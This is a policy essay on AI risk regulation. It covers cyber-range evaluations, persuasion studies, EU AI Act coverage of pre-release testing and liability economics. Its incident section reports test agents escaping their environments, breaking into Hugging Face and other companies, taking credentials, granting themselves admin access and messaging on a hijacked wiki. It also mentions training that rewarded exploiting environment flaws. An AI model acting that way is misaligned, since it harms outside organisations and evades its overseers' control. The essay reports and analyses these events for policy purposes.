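An attack on a computer network needs no materials or manual skill, so a model can carry out much more of it. Testers measure this ability on "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model tries to break into.

The UK AI Security Institute spent five months building a range called Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. Its earlier ranges contained a weak route for models to find. According to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the new range had stronger security and no planted route. The institute gave it to three OpenAI models, with the results that Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports:

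| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol only in July. All three models were tested on the same network, so the result is direct evidence that a better model alone can turn failure into success. The Astra models also did their own research, forming hypotheses and building tools, which the AI Security Institute had not seen on its ranges before. In April, the institute tested Claude Mythos Preview on an easier range with a planted route. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and was the first model to succeed there.

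Tests by the security company Irregular support the same conclusion. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which includes tests on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the most difficult category.

Some important conditions at Zero Energy favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies to the public version. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the network had automated security controls but no security team watching it, and that it was smaller than most company networks. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than the institute intended, roughly as if an attacker already had a foothold. The institute still regards the results as a minimum, because the models can probably do more than they could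 show on this one network.

The test therefore measures the chance of success in one setting, not the number of attempts or the loss per success. The cost suggests, though, that a criminal group could afford many attempts. At $168 each, 1,000 successful runs would cost about $168,000, which is a small sum for a group that steals millions.

### Flaws found and flaws exploited

VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) gives little sign of the surge in attacks through newly discovered flaws that one might expect if models are this good at breaking into networks. VulnCheck, a company that tracks which software flaws attackers use, found the first evidence of exploitation for 495 flaws in the first half of 2026. That was 1.4% of the number of flaws published, down from 1.9% a year earlier. Of 1,061 published flaws that researchers had found with the help of AI, attackers had exploited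 14, or 1.3%.

The percentage fell because the number of recorded flaws grew, while the number exploited early stayed roughly steady. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) reports that by July the number of recorded flaws was running more than 46% above an industry forecast. According to VulnCheck, attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, almost the same number as in 2024 and 2025.

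A further problem with the 1.3% is that it covers only published flaws, and people who publish a flaw are mostly trying to get it fixed. A criminal who finds one with a model keeps quiet, so the figure is almost no guide to what happens to flaws that attackers find. It also misses most of the flaws that defenders find. Anthropic reported more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, its programme for finding flaws in other organisations' software, but VulnCheck could trace only 126 published flaws to it.

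The number of flaws found is also a poor guide to the number of victims, since attackers can use one flaw against thousands of organisations and may not need a new flaw at all. Reports from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) are more useful. As of September, there had been record numbers of security updates but no comparable rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). By 24 November, the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

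The attackers used software that lets AI agents search for weaknesses and exploit them. One such tool, Artex, was reportedly used to attack the European Commission in October. The agency attributed the falling cost of attacks largely to the use of these tools with "cheap, capable open models" or illegally resold access to other models. None of the weaknesses was new, and basic security would have prevented nearly all the attacks the agency had seen. In most of the incidents that summer in which models reached real systems during testing, the models also got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords.

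In the formula's terms, these attackers gained mainly in the number of attempts. An agent can keep running until it has tried every hospital in the country, including any that left an old account open. The attackers did this without the most advanced models, which is a problem for a law that ties systemic risk to those models. Supporters of use-based rules can also point out that ordinary security measures would have stopped the attacks. But AI still caused the rise in attempts, and some hospitals may not fix their weaknesses in time even if all are told to.

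How long the most advanced models stay ahead also matters. In 2025, the AI Security Institute found that open-weight models trailed the leading ones on cyber tasks by 6 to 10 months. Its later testing found a shorter gap, though that was before the recent jumps in ability. If the gap stays that short, restricting the best model gives hospitals only a few months to update their software before open-weight models match it.

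Experts differ on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck told Infosecurity Magazine that the evidence so far favours defenders, because AI helps them find flaws before attackers do. Dave Chismon of the NCSC thinks AI will help attackers more in the short term, because organisations can't yet rely on it to defend a network by itself. These views are compatible because Garrity is talking about finding flaws, which AI already does well for defenders, while Chismon is talking about running defences. A hospital, for example, can't hand that job over to an agent that might shut down the wrong machine.

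### Persuasion: training matters more than size

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 people in Britain. The researchers used 19 language models to argue for positions on 707 political issues, and compared participants' opinions afterwards with those of a control group.

Larger models were slightly more persuasive. A tenfold increase in training compute went with a gain of about 1.6 percentage points. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, released at different times, differed by 3.5 points, a larger gap than a hundredfold increase in compute would predict. Most of the gain came from post-training, the training a developer gives a model after it has learned from a large body of text. Training aimed at persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive. Better instructions on how to argue made them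 up to 27% more persuasive, and instructions to supply plenty of facts and evidence were the most effective. Tailoring the message to the individual helped less.

With the right post-training, a small open-weight model could be as persuasive as a much larger commercial one. Researchers checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims and found that the methods that increased persuasiveness tended to reduce accuracy.

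These findings fit neither side of the dispute very well. Post-training changes the model itself, so the ability doesn't depend only on how someone uses the model. But a political campaign or a downstream developer can do the post-training on an open-weight model, and any user can write better instructions. The study therefore gives much more reason to care about who adapts a model and for what purpose than to single out the largest models.

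The models in that study date from 2025 or earlier. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reported that AI is now better than expert humans at persuading people in written conversation. This strengthens the evidence about ability but does not show how many voters would be affected. In the large study, people had agreed to take part and read what the model wrote. A campaign would first have to get voters to talk to its chatbot, which depends on social networks, advertising and how interested people are in politics. A change of opinion on a questionnaire may also fade before an election or have no effect on how the person votes.

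Loss per success is harder to define for persuasion than for a break-in. Every successful attack on a hospital is bad, but persuading someone may do them good. Researchers have used chatbots, for example, to talk people out of conspiracy theories. Whether a conversation does harm depends on whether the claims are true and whether the person knows who is behind them. A developer that hosts the model can check some of this, but the harmful part may be outside the conversation, as with the phishing email.

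### Measurements that would settle more of it

Most experiments change either the model or the setting. Changing both at once would tell regulators much more. Suppose testers gave an older and a newer model the same network, first with nobody watching it and then with a good security team, and got these invented results:

| | Older model breaks in | Newer model breaks in |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody watching | 10% of runs | 60% of runs |
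| Good security team | 1% of runs | 2% of runs |

In this case, the newer model would be far more dangerous to a neglected network, but good defences would stop nearly all its attacks. That would be a strong argument for spending on hospital security. If it succeeded in 40% of runs against the security team, defences would no longer be enough, and the case for controlling access to the model would be much stronger. The AI Security Institute plans to separate breaking in from moving around inside a network in its next version of Zero Energy, but adding human defenders would do more to settle this dispute. Testers should also run the public version with its safeguards on, since that is what most attackers can get.

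To learn how often people attempt attacks, regulators need counts from outside the laboratory. Developers know how many accounts they close because users tried to break into networks, and hospitals know how many attacks they face. If both reported those numbers in a consistent form, researchers could compare the months before and after a major release. Staged releases would help, because some models reach a small group of approved customers well before the public. However, attackers' tools and targets would also be changing over the same months.

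In biology, the obvious next step is another laboratory trial, with current models and more people. If 6.6% of the internet group succeeded again, the trial would need about 320 people in each group to detect a doubling of that rate by the usual statistical standards, roughly four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. Easier tasks would reduce the number needed but would be less realistic. Reflection has started laboratory trials for its more capable models.

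Incident counts will not settle the question for biological weapons. If models tripled the rate of serious attacks from one to three every 100 years, there would still be about a 74% chance of seeing none in the next ten years, compared with 90% at the old rate. A decade without an attack would therefore be weak evidence that the models were safe, whereas a few months of good data on cyberattacks could show a change.

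## Whether duties should begin before a model is released

Developers do much of their riskiest testing before a model has any customers, because they want to know what it can do before deciding how to release it. In 2026 some of these tests harmed outside organisations, with no product or deployer involved. These incidents challenge both regulation by use and regulation by model, especially the AI Act's rule that most duties on models start when the developer places the model on the market.

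### The incidents of 2026

In the most serious incident, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems over several days from 10 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents left their test environment while the company was testing, under weaker safeguards than its public products have, how well they could attack computer systems. An internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release was mainly responsible. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, copying private evaluation data stored on Hugging Face into a public dataset.

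According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, another cloud company, and read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's own systems. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected.

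OpenAI had missed earlier signs. An internal team noticed forbidden internet access in late May. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop.

The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes three incidents, the earliest in April, in which Claude models got unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the test environment.

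In the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's production data. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company, and used that company's credentials to gain further access. An internal research model broke into another company's application, then stopped when it concluded the target was real. By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

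The last episode did much less damage. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki in the spring and exchanged messages there for two months in roughly 18,000 posts, but stole nothing. Outside researchers discovered the posts, and OpenAI confirmed the episode on 5 September.

The Anthropic incidents give some support to the view that the danger lies in a model's setting. Anthropic blames the test arrangements more than the models, and a properly closed environment would have kept all three models away from real companies. But the models responded differently to evidence that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 continued its attack, while the newest model stopped. Anthropic rightly warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison. At OpenAI, the training probably contributed,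 because it had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting weaknesses in their environment.

Whichever cause mattered more, OpenAI controlled both the model and the tests. Rules that start on release would not have applied to the model, because OpenAI never released it.

### What the AI Act exempts

Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development before a developer places a model on the market. The exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and research still has to comply with other EU law.

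Recital 97 gives the fullest explanation of when duties start. In the copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, developers' obligations apply once they have placed a general-purpose model on the market. Building their own model into their own product counts as placing it on the market. The obligations do not apply to a model used only for the developer's internal processes, provided those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. For example, a model used only to edit the minutes of staff meetings would probably be exempt.

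The recital adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations", but its next sentence excludes from the definition any model used before release "for the sole purpose of research, development and prototyping". These sentences are hard to reconcile, and lawyers disagree about which should carry more weight.

On the narrow reading, the exclusion for research means that a developer's duties don't begin until it releases the model. The word "always" means only that a developer can't avoid its duties by using a released systemic-risk model for internal work. Küsters takes this view in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, written for the German think tank cep. He concludes that the intrusion probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules because OpenAI had not released the affected model and was testing it internally. He considers the gap structural because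 developers do their most demanding tests of dangerous abilities before release.

The exception for real-world testing probably does not fill this gap. The Act defines such testing as a trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather reliable data, and OpenAI did not intend to run a trial on Hugging Face's servers.

On the opposing reading, a developer has to manage systemic risk throughout a model's life. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said in October that the Act "covers the whole life cycle of these models", as quoted in The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models count that life from the start of the main training run. Companies that sign the Code of Practice similarly recognise that they should manage systemic risks "during development that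 occurs before and after" release, according to the text reproduced as Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They also agree to run quick evaluations at set points and a full risk assessment before placing the model on the market.

The Commission has gone a little further, telling MLex (2026) that internal use of a model, including the kind of testing OpenAI and Anthropic did, might count as placing the model on the market. It said it would assess each incident individually. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty". Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex that the Act should not leave a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves a controlled environment and operates in the real world.

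Uuk is right that such a gap would be undesirable, but the Act may still contain one, because legislators sometimes leave gaps by accident. Lagodinsky accepts that the Act would need updating if the exemption is as broad as some people think.

A middle position makes the duties depend on what the company does with the model. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) examines "internal deployment", in which a developer makes a model available for use inside the company. OpenAI's staff had access to GPT-4 for six months before the public did, and some models never leave the company. Pistillo, who works for the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, thinks the Act arguably covers internal deployment, except for models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. The Act would still not cover testing before internal deployment.

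On this view, a model that writes code for a company's engineers every day could be covered, though it would not have been a month earlier, when researchers were still testing it. This is a sensible place to draw the line, but some of the argument depends on rules for AI systems rather than models. Those rules refer to a provider's "own use in the Union", which might exclude work that an American company does in California.

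### Applying the readings to the unreleased model

For OpenAI's research model, the narrow reading has a strong basis in the Act's text. Placing a model on the market means first supplying it there for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity. A company that tests its own model on its own computers doesn't seem to be supplying it to anyone. If OpenAI used the model only for research, the model also falls outside the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, so it cannot be one with systemic risk, however dangerous its abilities are.

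Pistillo separates two questions: whether the Act applies to a model that stays inside the company and, if it does, what the developer must do before release. The references to a model's whole lifecycle address only the second question. They can require OpenAI to have taken care while developing a model that it later sells. It is much less clear that they apply to a model that OpenAI never sells, because nothing ever brings that model under the Act.

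| Model | If duties start on release | If duties cover the whole lifecycle |
|---|---|---|
| Research model that the developer never releases | No duties | Duties only if internal use counts as placing it on the market |
| Early version of a model released later | Duties from release | Duties during development too |
| Unreleased model that staff use for everyday work | Probably no duties | Duties if internal use counts, which is more plausible here |
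| Released model that the developer tests again | Duties apply | Duties apply |

Whether a tested model was an early version of a released one could matter in this case. Axios reports that in a separate test on 19 July, another internal model, from the same family as Astra, gave itself administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal services. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra. If the July model was an early version of GPT-6 Astra, the test was part of the lifecycle of a model now on the market.

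The Commission has a more direct argument based on GPT-5.6 Sol. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, points out that this model has been released and is available in Europe, so OpenAI has a duty to secure it and to report serious incidents. Article 2(8) excludes only testing before release. OpenAI might reply that GPT-5.6 Sol played a minor part. The order of events could also matter, because the model launched publicly in the same month as the intrusion. The Commission's argument would still be stronger than claiming that OpenAI placed a secret research model on the European market.

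OpenAI has also signed the Code, under which each company's safety framework must take account of the models the company is "developing, making available on the market, and/or using". The Commission could therefore ask whether OpenAI followed its own framework without first proving that the Act covers the research model. But a voluntary code can't create duties for a model that the Act excludes.

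### The AI Office's first inquiries

All of the intrusions happened before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, although the duties had applied for a year by then. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. The office asked developers of models with systemic risk additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

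Virkkunen described the requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked developers how they prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give to outside evaluators, and how they monitor models after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Virkkunen did not name the recipients. The requests came only weeks after the incidents, but they covered more than what had happened at Hugging Face.

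Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act, and in September the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from the company about the German wiki. These reports do not establish whether the Act required them, because a company may choose to report an incident rather than argue about it later.

It is also unclear which duty the wiki report fulfilled. The Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code sets deadlines of five days for cybersecurity breaches and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Next Web points out that unintended behaviour with no measurable harm has no obvious deadline. The Commission would not disclose when OpenAI sent the report, so outsiders cannot tell how long the company waited.

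The AI Office's inquiries became more specific in October. OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Euronews broke the news on 14 October in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). A few days earlier, Virkkunen had told the Act's scientific panel that the office's questions covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. That question is about testing as much as about products, which suggests that the office does not accept the narrowest reading of its powers.

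On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. In the latest account, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, dated 6 December, Stanciuc (2026) reports that proceedings could open in December or slip to January, and that the Commission has asked whether the breaches affected any EU-based organisations. A Commission spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies.

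Bloomberg's sources also described a possible legal theory that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission could then argue that a company responsible for advanced models should have foreseen that such tests might go wrong, without having to treat the intrusion itself as the offence. But it would still have to connect the failure to a model that the Act covers, and legal experts were already questioning in October whether the Act applies to testing at all. If the Commission opens proceedings and imposes a penalty, the EU's courts may decide what "always" means in Recital 97.

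### Internal use in US law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, addresses internal use much more directly, so its duties do not depend on whether a laboratory test counts as a sale. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that covers, in words quoted by Pistillo, "catastrophic risk resulting from the internal use" of their frontier models, and to send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of that risk.

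California's law is limited to catastrophic risk, which it defines as a risk that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The damage at Hugging Face was probably far below either threshold. But the duty to assess risk applies before anything goes wrong, so an incident with modest damage can reveal a poor assessment. A model that breaks into dozens of servers during a test might have reached a hospital or a power company instead.

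New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027, so neither applied to the incidents of 2026. Both broadly follow California's approach of requiring developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. How far they apply before a model is released will depend on whether the frameworks must cover models that only a developer's own staff use, and on whether an event during testing counts as a reportable incident.

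Lawmakers can easily exempt the events that worry them from a reporting duty, as one federal bill shows. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July and cited the Hugging Face intrusion as an example of the danger. But according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill requires incident reports only for events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses), and the intrusion happened during structured testing. The draft dates from 13 July, before Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion, so its drafters could not have had this case in mind.

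### What earlier duties would cost

Lagodinsky argues that the risk arises when the technology exists rather than when the public gets access to it, which would justify starting duties before release. The incidents support him, at least for models that can attack computers by themselves. Developers often hold back their most capable models, and they switch off safeguards to measure what those models can do. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test, so it had no contract under which it could demand better precautions. Two of the organisations that Claude models broke into might never have known if Anthropic had not checked.

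Küsters adds that nearly everything the public knows about the OpenAI intrusion comes from companies that chose to disclose it. He compares AI with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones. A prototype that crashes can hurt people on the ground, just as an airliner can.

Researchers reasonably worry about extending the law to work done before a model is released. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that the Act may already make scientists liable when they publish a paper's models or code on platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face, despite its stated aim of not interfering with research. A university group with no lawyers might respond by publishing less. This is a good reason to keep the research exemption for most of the field, but a weaker objection to duties on the companies that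 train the most advanced models. The chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties.

A more serious drawback is that earlier duties could discourage the safety testing they are supposed to improve. Anthropic believes that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour it found. That might lead legislators to require the same safeguards during tests, but testers would then learn how good the safeguards are and very little about what the model could do if someone got around them. A better law would require secure test environments and good monitoring, and let developers test the model without its usual safeguards.

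Secure test environments also have drawbacks. A completely isolated test is less realistic because real attackers use the internet, and Anthropic wants the field to discuss how much realism is worth the added risk. Outside evaluators would need to be as secure as the developers who hire them, which could be expensive for a small firm. Still, Anthropic has concluded that test environments increasingly need to be as secure as any other system its models run in. A legal duty to meet that standard would mostly require companies to do what one of them already accepts is necessary.

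Penalties need more care, because if every discovery of an incident led to a fine, a company's lawyers might advise it not to search. Anthropic found its incidents because it chose to search old test runs. The Code partly addresses this problem by recognising that a report of a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". A regulator could go further and treat late or incomplete reports more harshly than the incidents themselves.

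Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to make companies publish records of what their engineers asked for and what their agents then did, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Such records would help outsiders check a company's account, but they could reveal weaknesses that the victims have not yet fixed. Anthropic withheld most of its transcripts for this reason. Reporting confidentially to the regulator first and releasing a public version later would avoid much of this problem.

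None of these duties requires a regulator to approve each experiment. An approval system would be far more burdensome, and officials would have to judge a model's dangers before anyone had measured them.

The threshold for a report would be the hardest part to write. If it depends on serious harm, the German wiki falls below it, even though the agents' habit of exchanging messages was a warning of what happened at Hugging Face. If companies had to report every unintended behaviour, the regulator would get more reports than it could handle, because models under test find unintended shortcuts all the time. A workable rule might cover any case in which a model gets access to an outside system without permission, whether or not it does damage. That would include Hugging Face, the three organisations that Claude models reached and the wiki. Companies would also need a duty to monitor tests, because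 the rule would depend on somebody noticing the access.

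## Who is best placed to prevent the harm

During a test, the developer controls both the model and the environment it runs in, so there is little doubt that the developer should be responsible for preventing harm. After release, several businesses may each be able to prevent the same harm, and the law has to assign the duty to one of them or divide it among them.

In *The Cost of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should minimise the total cost of accidents, including the cost of preventing them. If any one of several people could have prevented an accident, the cost should fall on whoever could have done so most cheaply. Economists who study law call this person the "cheapest cost avoider". Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998), in an encyclopedia article on liability, explain that this may be the person who caused the harm, the victim or a third party.

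It matters whom the law holds responsible, because finding everyone concerned and reaching an agreement before an accident usually costs too much. If bargaining cost nothing, the law's choice would hardly matter, since the people at risk could pay whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply to do so.

### One flaw and 500 businesses

Suppose 500 businesses use the same model, and a flaw in it gives each a 1% chance of losing €1 million in a given year. The expected loss is €10,000 a year for each business and €5 million for all of them together. A business can protect itself completely for €30,000 a year by adding its own filter and paying someone to maintain it, but none does, because that is three times its expected loss.

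The developer can repair the model itself for €2 million a year, which removes 80% of the risk for everyone.

| Who acts | Cost of prevention | Expected loss that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | €0 | €5 million | €5 million |
| All 500 businesses | €15 million | €0 | €15 million |
| The developer | €2 million | €1 million | €3 million |

The developer is clearly the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. *Principles for product liability with application to AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the general reason that a company can change a design once and spare every user from having to be constantly careful.

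However, the developer may not make the repair voluntarily, since it would pay the €2 million while its customers got the €4 million benefit. The customers could cover the cost by paying €4,000 each, half of what each would save. But they would first have to learn about the flaw and find one another, and each would do best by letting the other 499 pay. The developer could charge more for a safer model, but only if customers could tell that it was safer. A legal duty to make the repair avoids these problems.

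Each business that uses the model gains €8,000 from the repair, so the repair is worth making only if more than 250 businesses use it. This gives some support to critics who want a developer's duties to depend partly on a model's reach.

### When the hospital knows more

Now suppose that the flaw matters at only one hospital. The model summarises patients' letters and sometimes leaves out how well their kidneys work. Most hospitals can tolerate this, but this one has a large kidney unit, where an ordinary dose of a common drug can be dangerous. The hospital faces a 10% chance of a €1 million loss, so its expected loss is €100,000. A pharmacist could check the summaries for €30,000 and prevent nine-tenths of the harm, reducing the expected loss by €90,000. If the developer would have to spend €2 million to learn about the hospital's patients and adapt the model to them, the hospital is better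 placed to carry the duty.

Similarly, the Cato Institute's *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users' Securities Violations* argues that a securities firm, which may have a dedicated compliance team, is far better placed than the developer of a generic model to prevent breaches of securities law.

The developer may still be able to help, because the pharmacist needs to know what the model tends to leave out. Nicholson Price and Glenn Cohen, writing about medical AI, conclude that neither the developer nor the hospital is "precisely in position to be the cheapest cost avoider". *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a working paper from the research organisation LawAI, quotes them and adds the example of someone who relies on false medical information from an AI system. The developer could have trained the model to be more cautious, the deployer could have added a warning, a platform could have labelled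 the content, and the user could have checked it. Reasonable people will disagree about which of these would have been cheapest.

Calabresi's principle works best when one party's care is enough to prevent the harm. Schäfer and Schönenberger explain that when an accident depends on what both parties do, each should take care up to the point where another euro spent on care would prevent less than a euro of harm. For the kidney unit, that could mean the developer documents the model's common omissions and the hospital pays the pharmacist.

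Letting a court decide after an accident which party could have avoided it at the lowest cost can weaken both parties' incentives to take precautions. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa (2004), in *Least Cost Avoidance*, consider two parties who do not know each other's costs and so cannot predict which of them the court will choose. Each party's precautions make an accident less likely and so reduce the risk of liability for both, but only the party who takes them pays, so both spend too little. They show that regulation removes this problem, which is an argument for telling the developer and the hospital in advance what each has to do.

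### When the victim is an outsider

In the example with 500 businesses, each business risked its own money. Suppose instead that the losses fall on people who have no contract with the businesses or the developer, and that a local fix costs only €3,000. Each fix would prevent €10,000 of expected harm, but unless the law makes a business pay for that harm, it has no financial reason to buy the fix. Bargaining between the developer and its customers doesn't solve this, because nobody is bargaining for the victims.

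When the stranger attacks the hospital's network, there may be no deployer. In one sense the stranger is the cheapest avoider, since he could prevent the harm by leaving the hospital alone. The LessWrong post makes this argument about malicious users in general, and adds that designing a product to defeat malice is very hard because an intelligent adversary can react to the design without the designer being able to react to him. *Mapping AI Policy* also suggests that the end user may be the cheapest avoider in cases of intentional misuse.

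That justifies punishing the stranger, but a legal duty is unlikely to stop him. Schäfer and Schönenberger note that people take too little care when they expect to remain anonymous or when the damage could exceed what they own. Both may well be true of someone who attacks a hospital from his bedroom. The more useful question is who can prevent the harm most cheaply among those the law can influence, such as the hospital, the makers of its software and the developer of the model.

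A hospital already has a strong reason to guard against attacks, but its precautions mostly protect only itself. A developer that closes an attacker's account protects every hospital the attacker might have targeted, at least until the attacker finds another model. The developer of a hosted model can also change its filters the day after it discovers a new kind of attack.

### How a rule on one company changes what another does

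All these examples treat the other companies' behaviour as fixed. But if the law makes a software firm responsible for safety, the model's developer may decide to do less. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, since published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, study this possibility with a mathematical game. The players are a developer and a specialist company that adapts the developer's model for a particular market, as the software firm did for recruitment. The game has five steps:

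1. A regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the developer, the specialist or both.
2. The two companies agree on how to share the revenue.
3. The developer builds a model with some level of safety.
4. The specialist adapts the model and can make it safer.
5. Customers buy the product, paying more if it is safer, and the companies share the revenue.

Either company can walk away, in which case both get nothing.

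In the simplest version, safety is a single number. The developer brings the model to level *b*, and the specialist brings the final product to level *s*, which can't be lower than *b*. Revenue is *r* × *s*, of which the developer gets a share *d*. The payoffs are:

developer: *d* × *r* × *s* − *c* × *b*²

specialist: (1 − *d*) × *r* × *s* − *k* × (*s* − *b*)²

The constants *c* and *k* set the two companies' costs. Because the costs are squared, each further improvement costs more than the last. Suppose that *r*, *c* and *k* are all 1 and the companies split the revenue equally. Without regulation, the developer raises safety to 0.25, the point where a little more would cost it as much as its half of the extra revenue. The specialist adds another 0.25 for the same reason. The product's safety is then 0.5, and each company earns 0.1875.

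Suppose the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.49, which is below its current level. The developer then knows that the specialist will have to reach 0.49 even if the developer spends nothing on safety. Spending nothing lowers the developer's revenue slightly, from 0.25 to 0.245, but saves all its costs, so its profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.245. The specialist has to do all the safety work and makes almost no profit, though enough to stay in the market. The final product is less safe than it was without the rule.

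Without a rule, the developer could also have spent nothing, but the specialist would then have stopped at 0.25 and the developer would have earned only 0.125. The developer's saving depends on the law forcing the specialist to make up the difference.

With the same costs and an equal split, the formulas of Laufer and colleagues give these results:

| Minimum safety level | Developer's model | Final product | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
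|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| 0.60 for the specialist | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.50 for the developer | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| 0.50 for the developer and 1.00 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 that applies only to the specialist makes the product less safe, by up to a quarter. Below 0.375, the developer earns more by carrying on as before. A minimum above 0.5 makes the product safer, but the developer keeps the benefit and the specialist makes no profit. A "weak" rule here means one that requires no more than the companies would have done anyway.

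Laufer and colleagues prove that with costs of this form, whatever the exact numbers, there is always some weak rule on the specialist alone that backfires. This holds however the companies split the revenue, as long as neither takes all of it. They found the same effect in a version of the game where the companies invest in performance as well as safety.

Their other main result is more encouraging. In the last row of the table, the product is twice as safe as without regulation and both companies earn more. Each would have invested more if it could have relied on the other to do the same. But once the developer has paid for a safer model, the specialist earns more by stopping early, so its promise to continue isn't credible. A rule that covers both companies makes it credible, which may be one reason companies sometimes ask to be regulated.

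In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares the backfiring rule to a law that requires restaurants to inspect every ingredient but places no requirements on their suppliers. He also says that the game does not measure the effect of any existing law. How well its results apply to real AI companies depends on its assumptions.

The game's most important assumption is that customers pay more for safety. If they paid only for performance, and safety did not come as a by-product, neither company would invest in safety without a rule, so a weak rule would have no voluntary investment to reduce. This is closer to the case of an attack whose victim isn't a customer. The payoffs also leave out victims' losses, so the game cannot show how much safety would be best for society.

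Another assumption is that the specialist can make up for what the developer leaves out. A software firm can add a filter to its recruitment tool, but it may be unable to stop the model from obeying instructions hidden in a CV. The more expensive such repairs are, the less the developer can cut back on safety before the specialist leaves the market and the developer loses the revenue. The game also has only one developer, whereas a real specialist might switch to a competitor with a safer model. Companies in the game always comply with the rules they face.

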